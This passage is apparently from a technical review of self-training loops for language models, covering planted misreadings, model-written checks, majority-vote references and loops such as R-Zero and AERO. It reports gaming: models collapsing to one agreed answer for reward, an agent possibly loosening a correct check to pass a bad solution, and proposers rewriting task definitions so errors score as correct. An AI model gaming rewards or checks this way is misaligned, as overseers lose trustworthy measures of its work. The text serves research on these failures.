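Training on the model's own programs didn't consistently strengthen the misreading. After strong planting, the share of answers that followed it fell from about 0.92 to 0.81, but other wrong answers replaced them. After weak planting, the share rose from 0.75 to 0.83 in one run and 0.88 in the other. The control also followed the misreading less often after weak planting, again without giving more correct answers. If we measured only how often the misreading appeared, these declines would look like a partial cure.

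### Why the better reference is an upper bound

Running the unplanted model's program helped in all four runs. In the one run that continued to six rounds, the share of correct answers reached 0.88. In the rounds that Chauhan and colleagues audited, 6–12% of the programs crashed because the model treated plain numbers as objects with a price attached. The crashes did little harm because no attempt could match a crash, so those tasks never entered training.

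But Chauhan and colleagues chose this second writer because they knew it rarely made the mistake they had planted. A developer training a real model usually doesn't know what the model misunderstands, and doesn't have a copy from before it acquired those misunderstandings. Chauhan and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what a separate writer can achieve.

The unplanted model also made a mistake that nobody had planted, sometimes counting "the k-th smallest" from zero when it wrote programs. It did this on 5–8% of these tasks in the strongly planted runs and 26–34% in the weakly planted ones, where the proposers worded their specifications differently. None of those specifications mentioned an index or a position that might have justified counting from zero. When the same model answered test questions directly, it made this mistake only 5% of the time. The questions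 differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but having a model write a program doesn't guarantee that it reads the question more carefully than when it answers directly.

### Correct references that never reached training

The "k-th smallest" misreading barely changed, even though most of the reference answers for tasks with that phrase were correct. In the first round of one strongly planted run, the unplanted model's program gave the right answer on 395 of 428 checkable tasks, but the pass band admitted only one task with the phrase.

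The problem was the solver, which followed the misreading on practically every attempt. It therefore matched a correct reference in zero of eight attempts, and the pass band discards tasks with no matches. Even a 1% chance of a correct answer per attempt would have let through about 8% of the 395 tasks (1 − 0.99⁸), or roughly 30. After six rounds, the model still followed the misreading 96% of the time.

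The "at most" misreading was slightly weaker, which was enough for a correction to start. The fastest run, which also improved the most, admitted only 9 tasks in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114, as each round of training made correct attempts more common. The early counts therefore didn't predict how quickly a misreading would go away.

One additional run was an exception. The "k-th smallest" misreading began to weaken after the model had trained on just eight tasks about it, and fell to 61% by the fifth round. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that more attempts per task, hints or a demonstration from a teacher might help start a correction, but they tested none of these.

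### A new counting mistake

The model that learned to include the limit also began to include numbers above it. Suppose the list is 3, 7, 9, 7 and the question asks how many numbers are at most 8. The answer is 3 whether or not the limit counts, because 8 isn't in the list. A model with the new mistake answers 4, because it also counts the 9.

On questions where the limit wasn't in the list, such overcounts rose in the most successful run from 7% of answers to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. The weakly planted runs started at 1% and reached 24% and 18%. With the other references, overcounting stayed at or below 7%. Overcounting was most common when the list contained a number one above the limit, and it never happened when no number exceeded the limit, so the model hadn't simply learned to add one.

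The training tasks probably explain this. Across all the runs that used the unplanted model's programs, the limit was missing from the list in only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks. When the limit is in the list, counting up to the nearest number at or above it always gives the right answer, so the references could not correct a model that had learned this rule instead.

The selected reasoning may also have contributed. In 11% of the 840 training solutions that Chauhan and colleagues could analyze, the model listed a number above the limit and still reached the right count. The planted examples also always included the limit in the list, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

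### Proposers that rewrote the question

To remedy this, Chauhan and colleagues asked for tasks without the limit in two further runs, but none of the planted proposer's 2,061 checkable tasks left it out. The proposer kept putting the limit in the list and moved the request into the specification.

Sometimes it added a condition that its own example broke, such as "assuming no value is exactly n", so the specification no longer determined the answer. Other times it changed the definition, for instance by adding "the cap value itself does not count". That clause makes the misreading correct, so a careful second writer will produce the same reference as the planted model. Training on such a task rewards the model for leaving out the limit, even though the reference is right for the question as written.

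The planted misreading didn't cause this habit. When the unplanted model received the same request for one round, it left the limit out of the list in 46 of 170 checkable tasks. In the other 124, it added a condition 31 times and changed the definition 36 times. It never added such clauses when asked for ordinary "at most" tasks, so the wording of the request seems to have prompted them.

Chauhan and colleagues planned to find the useful tasks by looking for agreement between the planted and unplanted models' programs, since the two readings agree when the limit is absent from the list. But every checkable task this method selected had the limit in the list. The programs agreed because the specification had changed or the unplanted model had followed a condition that the example broke. Looking at the lists would have revealed the problem immediately.

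Both runs also corrected the original misreading more slowly, reaching 14% and 10% correct answers after three rounds. They had fewer ordinary "at most" tasks to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

### Systems that write their own checks

Many systems use a program that checks an attempt instead of computing a single answer. This suits tasks with several valid solutions, such as changing a customer's booking. The same difficulty arises if a model writes the check.

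Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, trained a model to use software tools, for example to return a shop order or book a flight. As proposer, the model first explores the available tools and then writes four things:

1. an instruction;
2. a verification function, which decides whether an attempt succeeded;
3. an example solution;
4. three examples of failure.

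The training program runs the code and keeps the task only if the verification function accepts the example solution and rejects all three failures. With Llama-3.1-8B as the proposer, 47.7% of tasks had a verification function that ran, 9.5% also had an example solution that passed it, and 5.2% met every condition.

The failure examples are needed because requiring an example solution to pass can raise the share of useless verification functions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 functions accept anything, and that example solutions pass only 10% of the other 950. The requirement would keep all 50 useless functions and 95 of the others, raising the useless share from 5% to 34%. When Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of attempts by hand, they found that the example solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of undeserved rewards. Adding the failure examples left no undeserved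 rewards in the sample.

The remaining errors mostly came from incomplete instructions, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" that didn't identify the order. Running the four parts against each other can't reveal these omissions, because the example solution already uses the missing information.

A misreading shared by all parts of a task could also pass every check. Suppose the instruction is to return every item that cost at most $50, and the model reads this as less than $50. The verification function would require the $50 items to stay in the order, the example solution would leave them there, and a failure example might return them. The task would pass because its parts are consistent, but a solver that followed the instruction correctly would get no reward. The hand-checked sample suggests that such mistakes were uncommon in the shop tasks, but the sample was small.

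Self-training on these tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B's average success rate on existing tests from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the same model judged attempts without a verification function, reached 12.9%. The new method also let the proposer explore before writing tasks, so the checks may not account for the whole difference. Imperfect model-written checks can evidently still support useful training. They also use information from outside the model. For example, a function can look up an order in the shop's database to confirm that it exists.

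*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar process at a larger scale, in which an AI agent built 1,827 environments with tasks for reinforcement learning. The agent writes a task, a solution and verification functions. If the solution fails, the agent revises either the solution or the functions until the solution passes. The solution can act only through the tools provided, so a passing solution shows that those tools are enough to satisfy the check. But the agent has to decide whether the solution or the check is wrong, and it could loosen a correct check to pass a bad solution.

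*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) also uses language models to write tasks with validation programs, in this case for copies of websites. The stated advantage of these programs over a model's judgment is that their results are deterministic. That makes the rewards repeatable, but a program with a mistaken condition will be wrong in the same way every time. Earlier experiments found such systematic errors more dangerous than random ones.

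### How reliable the checks are

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models write checks for 222 tasks from existing benchmarks. The models received the instruction and the environment for each task. The researchers then tested the models' programs on 4,993 hidden cases, which included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

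The checks accepted only 21–70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones. The main score is the sum of these two percentages minus 100, which is Youden's index (J) multiplied by 100. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a J of 0.62, and the worst had 0.11. J was above 0 for every model, so learning should still go in the right direction.

However, the results behind these averages are very uneven. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, 88–96% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checks that rejected every solution to their task. In separate tests of GPT-6 Astra, about a third of its checks rejected every solution. A pass band would remove those tasks, but a proposer reward of 1 minus the pass rate would reach its maximum on them unless it made an exception for unsolved tasks.

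The models could test their own checks, but the tests often relied on the same mistaken assumptions as the checks. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless query that the task allowed out of its list of permitted operations. Its trial solution didn't use that query, so testing couldn't reveal the omission. The trial also didn't pass, because the model had used up its allowance for running code, but it submitted the check anyway. The check then rejected all nine valid solutions.

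Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checks closely. In eight cases, the model had tested only solutions that its mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, none of its tests had shown a valid solution passing. The filter that Zhou and colleagues use requires a passing example, so it would catch the second problem but not the first.

People make mistakes in checks too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks and removed 45 because the original benchmarks' checks were faulty. In 35 of those, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

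### Writing the test before the code

When a model writes tests for its own program, it may repeat its mistakes even more often if it can see the program. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs the models had written for three standard sets of coding problems, then had models write tests to expose the faults.

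Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote independently. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no apparent difference. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately selected hard-to-find faults, so these rates don't describe ordinary code. The comparison still suggests that a proposer should write its tests from the specification, without seeing its own solution. But even the independent tests missed three-quarters of these faults, either because they contained the same misunderstanding or because they didn't include the right inputs.

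*Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen et al., 2025) introduces Sol-Ver, a training loop that depends on tests like these. Llama 3.1 8B writes programming problems, several solutions and a set of tests. It predicts the expected outputs from the problem description, reasoning first and taking a majority vote. If at least one solution passes every test, Sol-Ver treats both the solution and the tests as correct.

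It also uses them to identify wrong answers. Solutions that fail become negative examples, and so do any other outputs the model predicted for the same inputs. Suppose the problem asks for the numbers that are at most 7, and both a solution and its tests exclude 7. The loop would accept both as correct, reward the mistake, and train the model against a solution that correctly includes 7.

Despite this risk, Lin and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% in writing code and 17% in writing tests. A 20% relative gain would raise a score from 40 to 48. As in the earlier mathematics experiment, an average gain doesn't show whether particular mistakes remained.

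In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), the proposer writes a formal specification, the solver writes code from it, and a proof-checking program decides whether the code satisfies it. No sentence has to be translated into a program, so the specification can't contradict a separate English version of the task. However, the proposer can still write a specification that nobody would want, and the solver gets no practice at understanding ordinary requests.

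### Whether a different model is enough

Having another model write the program or the check would help if the two models made different mistakes. Software engineers have long tried a similar approach. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) found that separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

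Language models seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) both found correlated errors between models from different families. Chauhan and colleagues cite both studies and argue that a developer has to measure the overlap separately for each kind of error, but they didn't test a second model family themselves.

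The formula for J gives an estimate of how much overlap is tolerable. In the earlier example, the solver was right 10% of the time and repeated one particular misreading 85% of the time. J was −0.75 when the references came from a proposer that was also right only 10% of the time. If a second model writes the references and makes the same mistake half the time, J is 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.85)/0.9, or about 0.03, which gives almost no useful signal. If the second model makes the mistake a quarter of the time, J rises to 0.51. The second model can therefore make some mistakes, but it has to be right about this particular question clearly more often than not.

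A more cautious developer might keep only the tasks on which both models' programs agree. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, that would have removed every task that could correct the misreading. In the audited round, the planted model's program was wrong on all 431 checkable tasks, and the other model's program was either right or crashed, so the two never agreed. This filter prevents some false rewards, but the solver still can't learn from it anything that the proposer gets wrong every time.

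Training may also make shared errors more common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Chenyu Zhou studied models trained against a language-model judge with no reference answers. Wrong answers that fooled that judge also fooled judges from other families. Zhou studied judges rather than models that write references, but a similar pressure could arise if the proposer earns rewards for difficulty. A task looks hard when the solver understands it and the second model doesn't, so the proposer could earn more reward by writing sentences that the second model misreads.

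The problem also affects tests of finished models. In *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared six models on 349 tasks with maps and other geographic data. Claude Fable 5 wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers left it out of the comparison so that no model would be marked against its own work. But they included Claude-4.6-Opus, from the same developer, and any mistakes the two Claude models share could count in Opus's favor. Opus finished second, with 29.5% of tasks correct compared with 32.7% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, but we can't tell from the ranking whether it benefited.

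Besides using a second model, Pothuri and colleagues had three experts trace the reference solutions step by step and inspect the intermediate results. The experts found mistakes that automatic checks had missed, such as a slope calculation on elevation data that hadn't yet been converted to a suitable map projection. That program would have run normally and produced a plausible map with the wrong slopes.

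## Majority vote among the model's own answers

Experts are expensive, and a second model may share the first one's mistakes. A developer without either can ask the same model the same question many times and use its most common answer as the reference. This is the strongest case for using a model's own answers as references, because a vote can correct some of the errors in a single claimed output without outside information. Papers call this a majority vote, although the most common answer often gets less than half the votes.

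### Why a vote can beat a single claim

Suppose a model's claimed output is correct 40% of the time, and each of twelve wrong answers appears 5% of the time. If the model answers ten times and the loop breaks ties at random, the most common answer is right about 85% of the time, because the mistakes are spread over many different answers.

Now suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote among ten answers is then right only 27% of the time, and a vote among 64 about 5%. Extra answers identify the model's most common answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right.

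*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on competition mathematics became steadier as the number of answers per problem rose from 16 to 64. But in a run where the vote was wrong on almost every problem, the share of attempts giving the most common answer approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

A majority vote can make a task look easier than it is, but never harder. If the loop compares attempts with the most common answer among them, the pass rate is the share of attempts that gave that answer. The share that gave the right answer can't be larger, so the pass rate is never below the true accuracy. When the reference is the model's claimed output, a false claim can make even `print(1 + 1)` look impossible.

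### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a mathematics loop around this idea. The proposer (which they call the Challenger) and the solver start as copies of the same model but have separate weights. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the reference.
2. The proposer earns 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, where p̂ is the share of answers that match the reference. A question with five matches earns 1, one with eight earns 0.4, and one with ten earns nothing. The proposer loses some of this reward if the question resembles others in the same batch.
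3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver votes on each, and the loop keeps those with three to seven matches out of ten.
4. The solver trains on these questions and earns 1 for each answer that matches the recorded vote.

The proposer's prompt requires a final answer with every question, but neither reward uses that answer, so the proposer gains nothing from a false claim. It would take little effort to compare these claimed answers with the majority votes and find out which are more reliable.

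The proposer can still earn reward for unclear questions. Suppose it writes the question "How many days are there from Monday to Friday?" and half of the solver's answers are 4 and half are 5. The question earns the maximum reward and enters training, where the solver learns whichever reading won the vote. Huang and colleagues expect their filter to remove many ambiguous questions because the answers to them vary so much, but a question with two equally natural readings would pass.

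The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after three iterations. OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with further training.

| Starting model | Before | Untrained proposer | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 52.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 36.6 |

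R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero in all four cases, even though Absolute Zero's references come from a Python executor. But a mathematics test favors R-Zero, because it practiced mathematics while Absolute Zero practiced code, so the result doesn't mean that votes make better references than an executor.

### How much of the improvement comes from the vote

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen and colleagues give the proposer a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, and tell it to write a problem without solving it. The same weights then answer the problem four times, and the most common answer becomes the reference for both the proposer's and the solver's rewards. To check how much of the improvement came from learning the answer format, they ran a control that rewarded the solver for any answer in the right format.

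| Test | Before | Format-only reward | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

The format-only reward produced about 20% of the improvement in multiplication but about 70% of it in linear equations. The equation test has 100 questions, so the vote's advantage there is about five questions. Chen and colleagues also report each run's best score within 100 steps, which would hide any later decline.

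Training the proposer added little here too. With a proposer that never changed, the scores were 93.4% and 56.3%.

The programming loop uses the proposer's claimed test results instead of a vote. With it, a 3-billion-parameter coding model improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 problems, a gain of about nine problems. Like the earlier mathematics experiment with stated answers, this result suggests that a model can learn something from unverified claims, but the programming test had no format-only control.

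In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared training on majority-vote answers with training on correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems written by people, with 32 answers per vote. On two of the three training sets, voting matched the best score from training on correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final score from training on correct answers. At its peak, voting roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy on separate tests.

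The choice of model makes this result harder to interpret. Shafayat and colleagues note that spurious rewards, which carry no information about correctness, can improve some language models, and the earlier result with random rewards showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is one of them. If much of the improvement needs no information from the reference, voting and correct answers could produce similar scores even if the votes were often wrong.

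R-Zero has the same problem. Its gains were larger on the two Qwen models (7.4 and 5.1 points) than on the Llama-based ones (2.7 and 2.1). The models also differ in other ways, and without a format-only or random-reward control we can't separate the causes. Chen and colleagues' multiplication result is better evidence that a model learns something from the vote itself, because the control on the same model did much worse.

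### References that get worse as tasks get harder

A self-play loop is designed to produce harder tasks, but a model's majority vote becomes less reliable as tasks get harder. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows how this could happen. After 20 training steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated the division as about 3.69 but kept only the 3, so it answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts also drop the fraction, 235 becomes the reference, and an attempt that keeps the fraction gets no reward.

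Huang and colleagues measured the decline in R-Zero by comparing the recorded votes with GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions from each iteration. The votes were right 79% of the time in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The solver's individual answers to the same questions were right less often, at most 61%, 53.5% and 50.5% of the time. Voting should have this advantage when some of the wrong answers differ from one another, but the share of false references still rose from 21% to 37%.

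*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same model writes 1,000 mathematics and science problems per round and answers each one 16 times. The loop keeps problems whose answers have an entropy between 0.3 and 0.7, where 0 means the answers are all the same and 1 means they are all different.

When 16 votes split evenly between two answers, the entropy is only 0.25, so AERO treats the problem as mastered. The same split earns the maximum reward in R-Zero. AERO keeps only problems with at least three different answers, which makes it fairly likely that the most common answer is wrong.

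AERO replaces the vote with a second check. The model solves the problem two more times, once assuming that its most common answer is wrong and once assuming that its second most common answer is wrong. If both new solutions give the same answer, that answer becomes the reference; otherwise, the loop drops the problem.

The table shows the percentage of references that agreed with an outside model. Gao and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the outside model. The R-Zero columns come from a second test of the 4B model. This test used Gemini instead of GPT-4o and gave lower figures than the first.

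| Round | R-Zero, separate weights | R-Zero, shared weights | AERO, vote | AERO, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 63.4 | 70.0 | 72.3 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 32.6 | 44.5 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 33.8 | 43.3 | 61.0 |
| 5 | – | – | 35.1 | 50.9 |

The exact values are uncertain because the outside models also make mistakes, probably more on harder questions. In R-Zero's third round, the estimates from GPT-4o and Gemini differed by 14 points, though they were based on different samples. The decline is too large and too consistent for these mistakes to explain all of it.

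Filtering for difficulty makes the problem worse. A loop that keeps only tasks where the solver's answers disagree discards those where the majority vote is most reliable. A pass band doesn't have this drawback when an executor supplies the reference, because disagreement among the attempts can't change Python's output.

Sharing weights also seems to hurt. In R-Zero's shared-weight version, the votes were less accurate in every round, and the solver's mathematics score fell after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

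Reference accuracy alone doesn't determine when training starts to fail. R-Zero's 4B solver kept improving until the third round, when only about half the references were right, and then its score dropped from 49.1 to 46.5. A 0.6B version started to decline after the first round, when 71% of the references were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-written data also makes a model's output less varied and amplifies its biases.

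### When agreement replaces accuracy

Voting can also fail on a fixed set of problems, so harder tasks can't explain every failure. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment on the harder set, test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and the reward jumped at about the same time. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

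Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward (here, for agreement) without doing what the reward is meant to encourage.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions by majority vote. When asked how much sugar is needed to make a solution, the model correctly works out 68.4 grams and then gives 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it writes the right formula and again answers 0. All the attempts agree on 0, so each earns the full reward, and training has taught the model to ignore the results it works out.

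#### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) attributes both the early gains and the later collapse to *sharpening*. It argues that rewards from inside the model, despite their different designs, all make the answers the model already prefers more likely. This helps when the model's confidence matches its correctness and does damage when it doesn't. All the methods in the paper's experiments eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings.

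*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states mathematically that, for a single question, rewarding the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability toward 1, whether or not it is right. A wrong answer's probability approaches 1 whether it initially leads the right answer by 40% to 35% or by 90% to 5%.

If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately in this way, each question would end with the answer that was most common at the start, so the accuracy of a single attempt would rise to that of the starting model's vote. A model that is right on 40% of its attempts, but whose vote is right on 60% of the questions, would improve to 60% and then stop. Shafayat and colleagues' results on small test sets roughly fit this prediction. When they trained the model on the test questions, with its own majority vote as the reference answer, it did only a little better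 than the starting model's vote.

But training on one question also changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) identifies this as a cause of collapse. In its experiments, collapse was more likely with more training questions and with a less certain starting model. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even in much longer training. This qualifies the claim that collapse is inevitable.

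It also fits Shafayat and colleagues' observation that training on thousands of problems destroyed accuracy, while training on a set of 30 test problems didn't. They suggest that the model quickly settles on an answer to each of the 30 problems, after which all its attempts agree and the updates stop. With a large set, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its attempts disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem becomes an easy way to make them agree.

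Coupling between questions can also help. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* describes a protective form, in which what the model learns from some questions carries over to others, so that adding data may no longer cause collapse. A revised version of Shafayat and colleagues' paper reports that voting helped the model produce better references for the next round. The references can therefore improve for a while on a fixed set of problems. In R-Zero and AERO, however, the proposer kept writing problems, and the references got worse on them.

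#### Right answers that lose the vote

An average score can rise while the model gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on existing mathematics tests by majority vote. The models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably. They newly learned to solve only 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%.

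The damage depended heavily on the model. On a standard set of 500 problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8%, while Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them, got worse on only 0.8%.

The Llama model's average score on that set still rose, from 43.9% to 52.1%. That would be impossible if the model had ended up always failing every problem it got worse at. Either its accuracy on many of those problems fell only partway, or the score comes from an earlier point in training. Comparing 21.6% with 0.7% also makes voting look worse than it is, because the 0.7% leaves out problems that a model already solved sometimes and learned to solve more reliably.

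How the vote changes during training is still informative. On the problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the last third of training. Before the wrong answers took over, the winner often changed from one step to the next. Lin, Kuai and colleagues call this period the extinction window, because the right answer is still common enough to recover. Once the votes stopped changing, the right answer rarely came back.

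### Attempts to repair the vote

In every round, AERO's second check gave more accurate references than a majority vote, by up to 20 points, but selection may explain part of that advantage. The check drops problems on which the two new solutions disagree, and these are probably harder than average. If Gao and colleagues scored the vote on all the problems, its problems were harder on average.

The effect on training is better evidence. With the check, the model's average across nine benchmarks rose from 45.7 to 48.5, compared with 46.9 when a vote supplied the references. These are the best scores from five rounds, so the 1.6-point difference is modest support for the check.

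The check tests whether the model keeps an answer when prompted to doubt it. Suppose the two most common answers are 3 and 1, and 3 is right. The model has to return to 3 when told to assume that 3 is wrong, and also reach 3 when it reconsiders 1. If it switches answers each time, the loop drops the problem. But a model that strongly favors 1 can return to 1 both times, and the false reference passes.

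Shafayat and colleagues tried simpler remedies. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. This worked well but requires some outside labels. They also took all the votes from the starting model and never updated them. Training then stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, so updating the votes may have added little besides the risk of collapse. In self-play, however, each new task needs a new vote, and the starting model's votes would probably become less accurate as the tasks got harder.

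Their other remedy was to train on the easiest third of the problems. One version needed no labels because it chose the problems with the strongest agreement among the model's answers. Training on the easiest third delayed reward hacking and reached accuracy comparable to training on the whole set with correct answers. R-Zero does nearly the opposite, removing any question on which more than seven of ten answers agree.

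*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also favors strong agreement. It accepts the most common answer as a reference only if that answer has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Otherwise, training reinforces no answer and only discourages some unlikely ones.

Abstaining when the vote is weak helps partly because group-relative updates give each winning attempt more weight when fewer attempts agree. If three of ten attempts share the winning answer, each gets about 2.3 times the weight it would get if seven did. But abstaining can't help when most of the attempts agree on a wrong answer, and it discards many of the difficult tasks that a self-play loop is meant to produce.

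Other methods try to protect correct answers that are in the minority. Lin, Kuai and colleagues reduce the rewards while the winning answer keeps changing, give a small reward to other common answers, and skip some updates once a disputed vote has settled. For the Llama model, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The model averaged 29.2 across four tests, compared with 24.1 with ordinary voting. One of the headline results, a 54% relative improvement on a 2025 competition, amounts to only two or three of the competition's 30 problems.

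Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, compare whole solutions instead of counting answers. They look for a group of attempts with the same answer, similar reasoning and high confidence, so a small group of very similar attempts can beat a larger, more varied one. They derive a threshold for when this recovers the right answer. The method should help when right solutions resemble one another more than wrong ones do, but it would still pick a wrong answer if the model misread the task and confidently reasoned the same way every time.

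A developer could also have the model judge whether each answer is right. *J-Zero* (2026) combines a challenger, a solver and a judge in a loop that starts from no data. A judge can accept a correct minority answer that a vote would reject. However, if training rewards the solver for approved answers and also updates the judge's weights, the judge may drift toward approving everything. The solver would then get full reward even for wrong answers, so the loop must give the judge a separate reason to reject them.

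*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an outside tool to check the answers before weighting the votes, so the reference no longer comes only from the model. A calculator would show that 235 is wrong for the arithmetic problem above. If a question has two natural readings, a tool could confirm the calculation for either one, and the vote would still decide which answer became the reference.

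## Tasks written around an answer already known

In most of the loops so far, the proposer writes a question first and the reference answer comes later. A proposer can also start with an answer and write a question that leads to it, which is often easier. For example, a teacher who wants an equation with the solution 4 can multiply 4 by 3, add 5 and write 3x + 5 = 17 without solving anything.

Starting from a known answer gives the proposer an advantage over the solver, since it can write questions that it couldn't solve itself. But a question may have other correct answers. If the proposer squares 4 and asks which number has a square of 16, −4 is also correct, but a training program with 4 as its reference would mark it wrong.

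### Searching backward from an answer

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train models that answer factual questions with a search engine. It takes 50,000 answers from existing sets of training questions and discards the questions. Nearly half of the answers are people, dates or places. The proposer receives one answer and the number of searches that the question it writes should require.

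In one published example, the answer is Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon. The proposer first searches for the castle and its architect, Edwin Lutyens, and then for Lutyens's work with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll. It finds a garden that the two created at Hestercombe House. The finished question asks for the 20th-century castle in Devon by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver has to follow the chain in reverse, from the garden to Lutyens to the castle. It does this in two searches, although the proposer aimed for three.

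The answers come from datasets that people made, but the proposer writes new questions for them, so their source doesn't guarantee that they are correct references. "Castle Drogo" is a correct reference only if the new question leads to that answer and no other.

The training program therefore tests each question. It first drops any question that is empty or very short, contains the answer, or was written without searching. It then collects the documents that the proposer's searches returned, mixes in four unrelated ones, and gives them to a model that can't search. If this model doesn't reach the intended answer, the program drops the question.

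In principle the solver does this check itself, but the default checker in the experiments was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is larger than most of the models being trained. The method therefore gets some outside help, although Lu and colleagues describe it as needing no supervision.

The solver makes five attempts at each question that passes the check, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. The proposer earns nothing for a question that fails the check. In one run, the share of questions that passed the check rose from almost none to about half.

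Self-play raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. The base version, which had no instruction training, rose from 22.3 to 48.7. Because the two versions ended with similar scores, much of the base model's larger gain probably came from learning skills the instruction-trained version already had, such as calling the search engine. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 36.7 to 46.3. Search-R1-7B, which had already been trained on search tasks, improved only from 53.9 to 55.7.

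Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. With a fixed proposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 44.2, because the solver soon answered about 90% of the practice questions correctly.

### What happens without the check

Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the document check, and with different numbers of unrelated documents. The table gives average scores on the three general benchmarks and on the four that require several steps.

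| Version | General | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check, one unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check, four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training achieved almost nothing. This may be because the proposer's reward is highest for a question that doesn't fit its answer. The solver learns nothing when no attempt matches the reference, so its score would stay near the starting level instead of falling.

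Zhang and colleagues' mathematics solver did improve on unchecked references, but their reward threshold removed much of the incentive to write mismatched questions.

The unrelated documents help expose questions that are clear only to someone who has the proposer's sources. If the proposer reads five biographies and asks who was born earliest, a checker with the same five can answer, but a solver with all of Wikipedia can't tell which five people the question means. Adding a sixth biography, of someone born earlier, would expose the flaw. Four unrelated documents gave the best scores, but the multi-step results fall, rise and fall again as more are added, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

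#### Penalizing failed questions

In another run, Lu and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of −0.1 instead of 0 when a question failed the filters, including for format errors. The share of valid questions fell toward zero, and the proposer's output became more random. The solver's reward kept rising because it was repeatedly practicing old questions.

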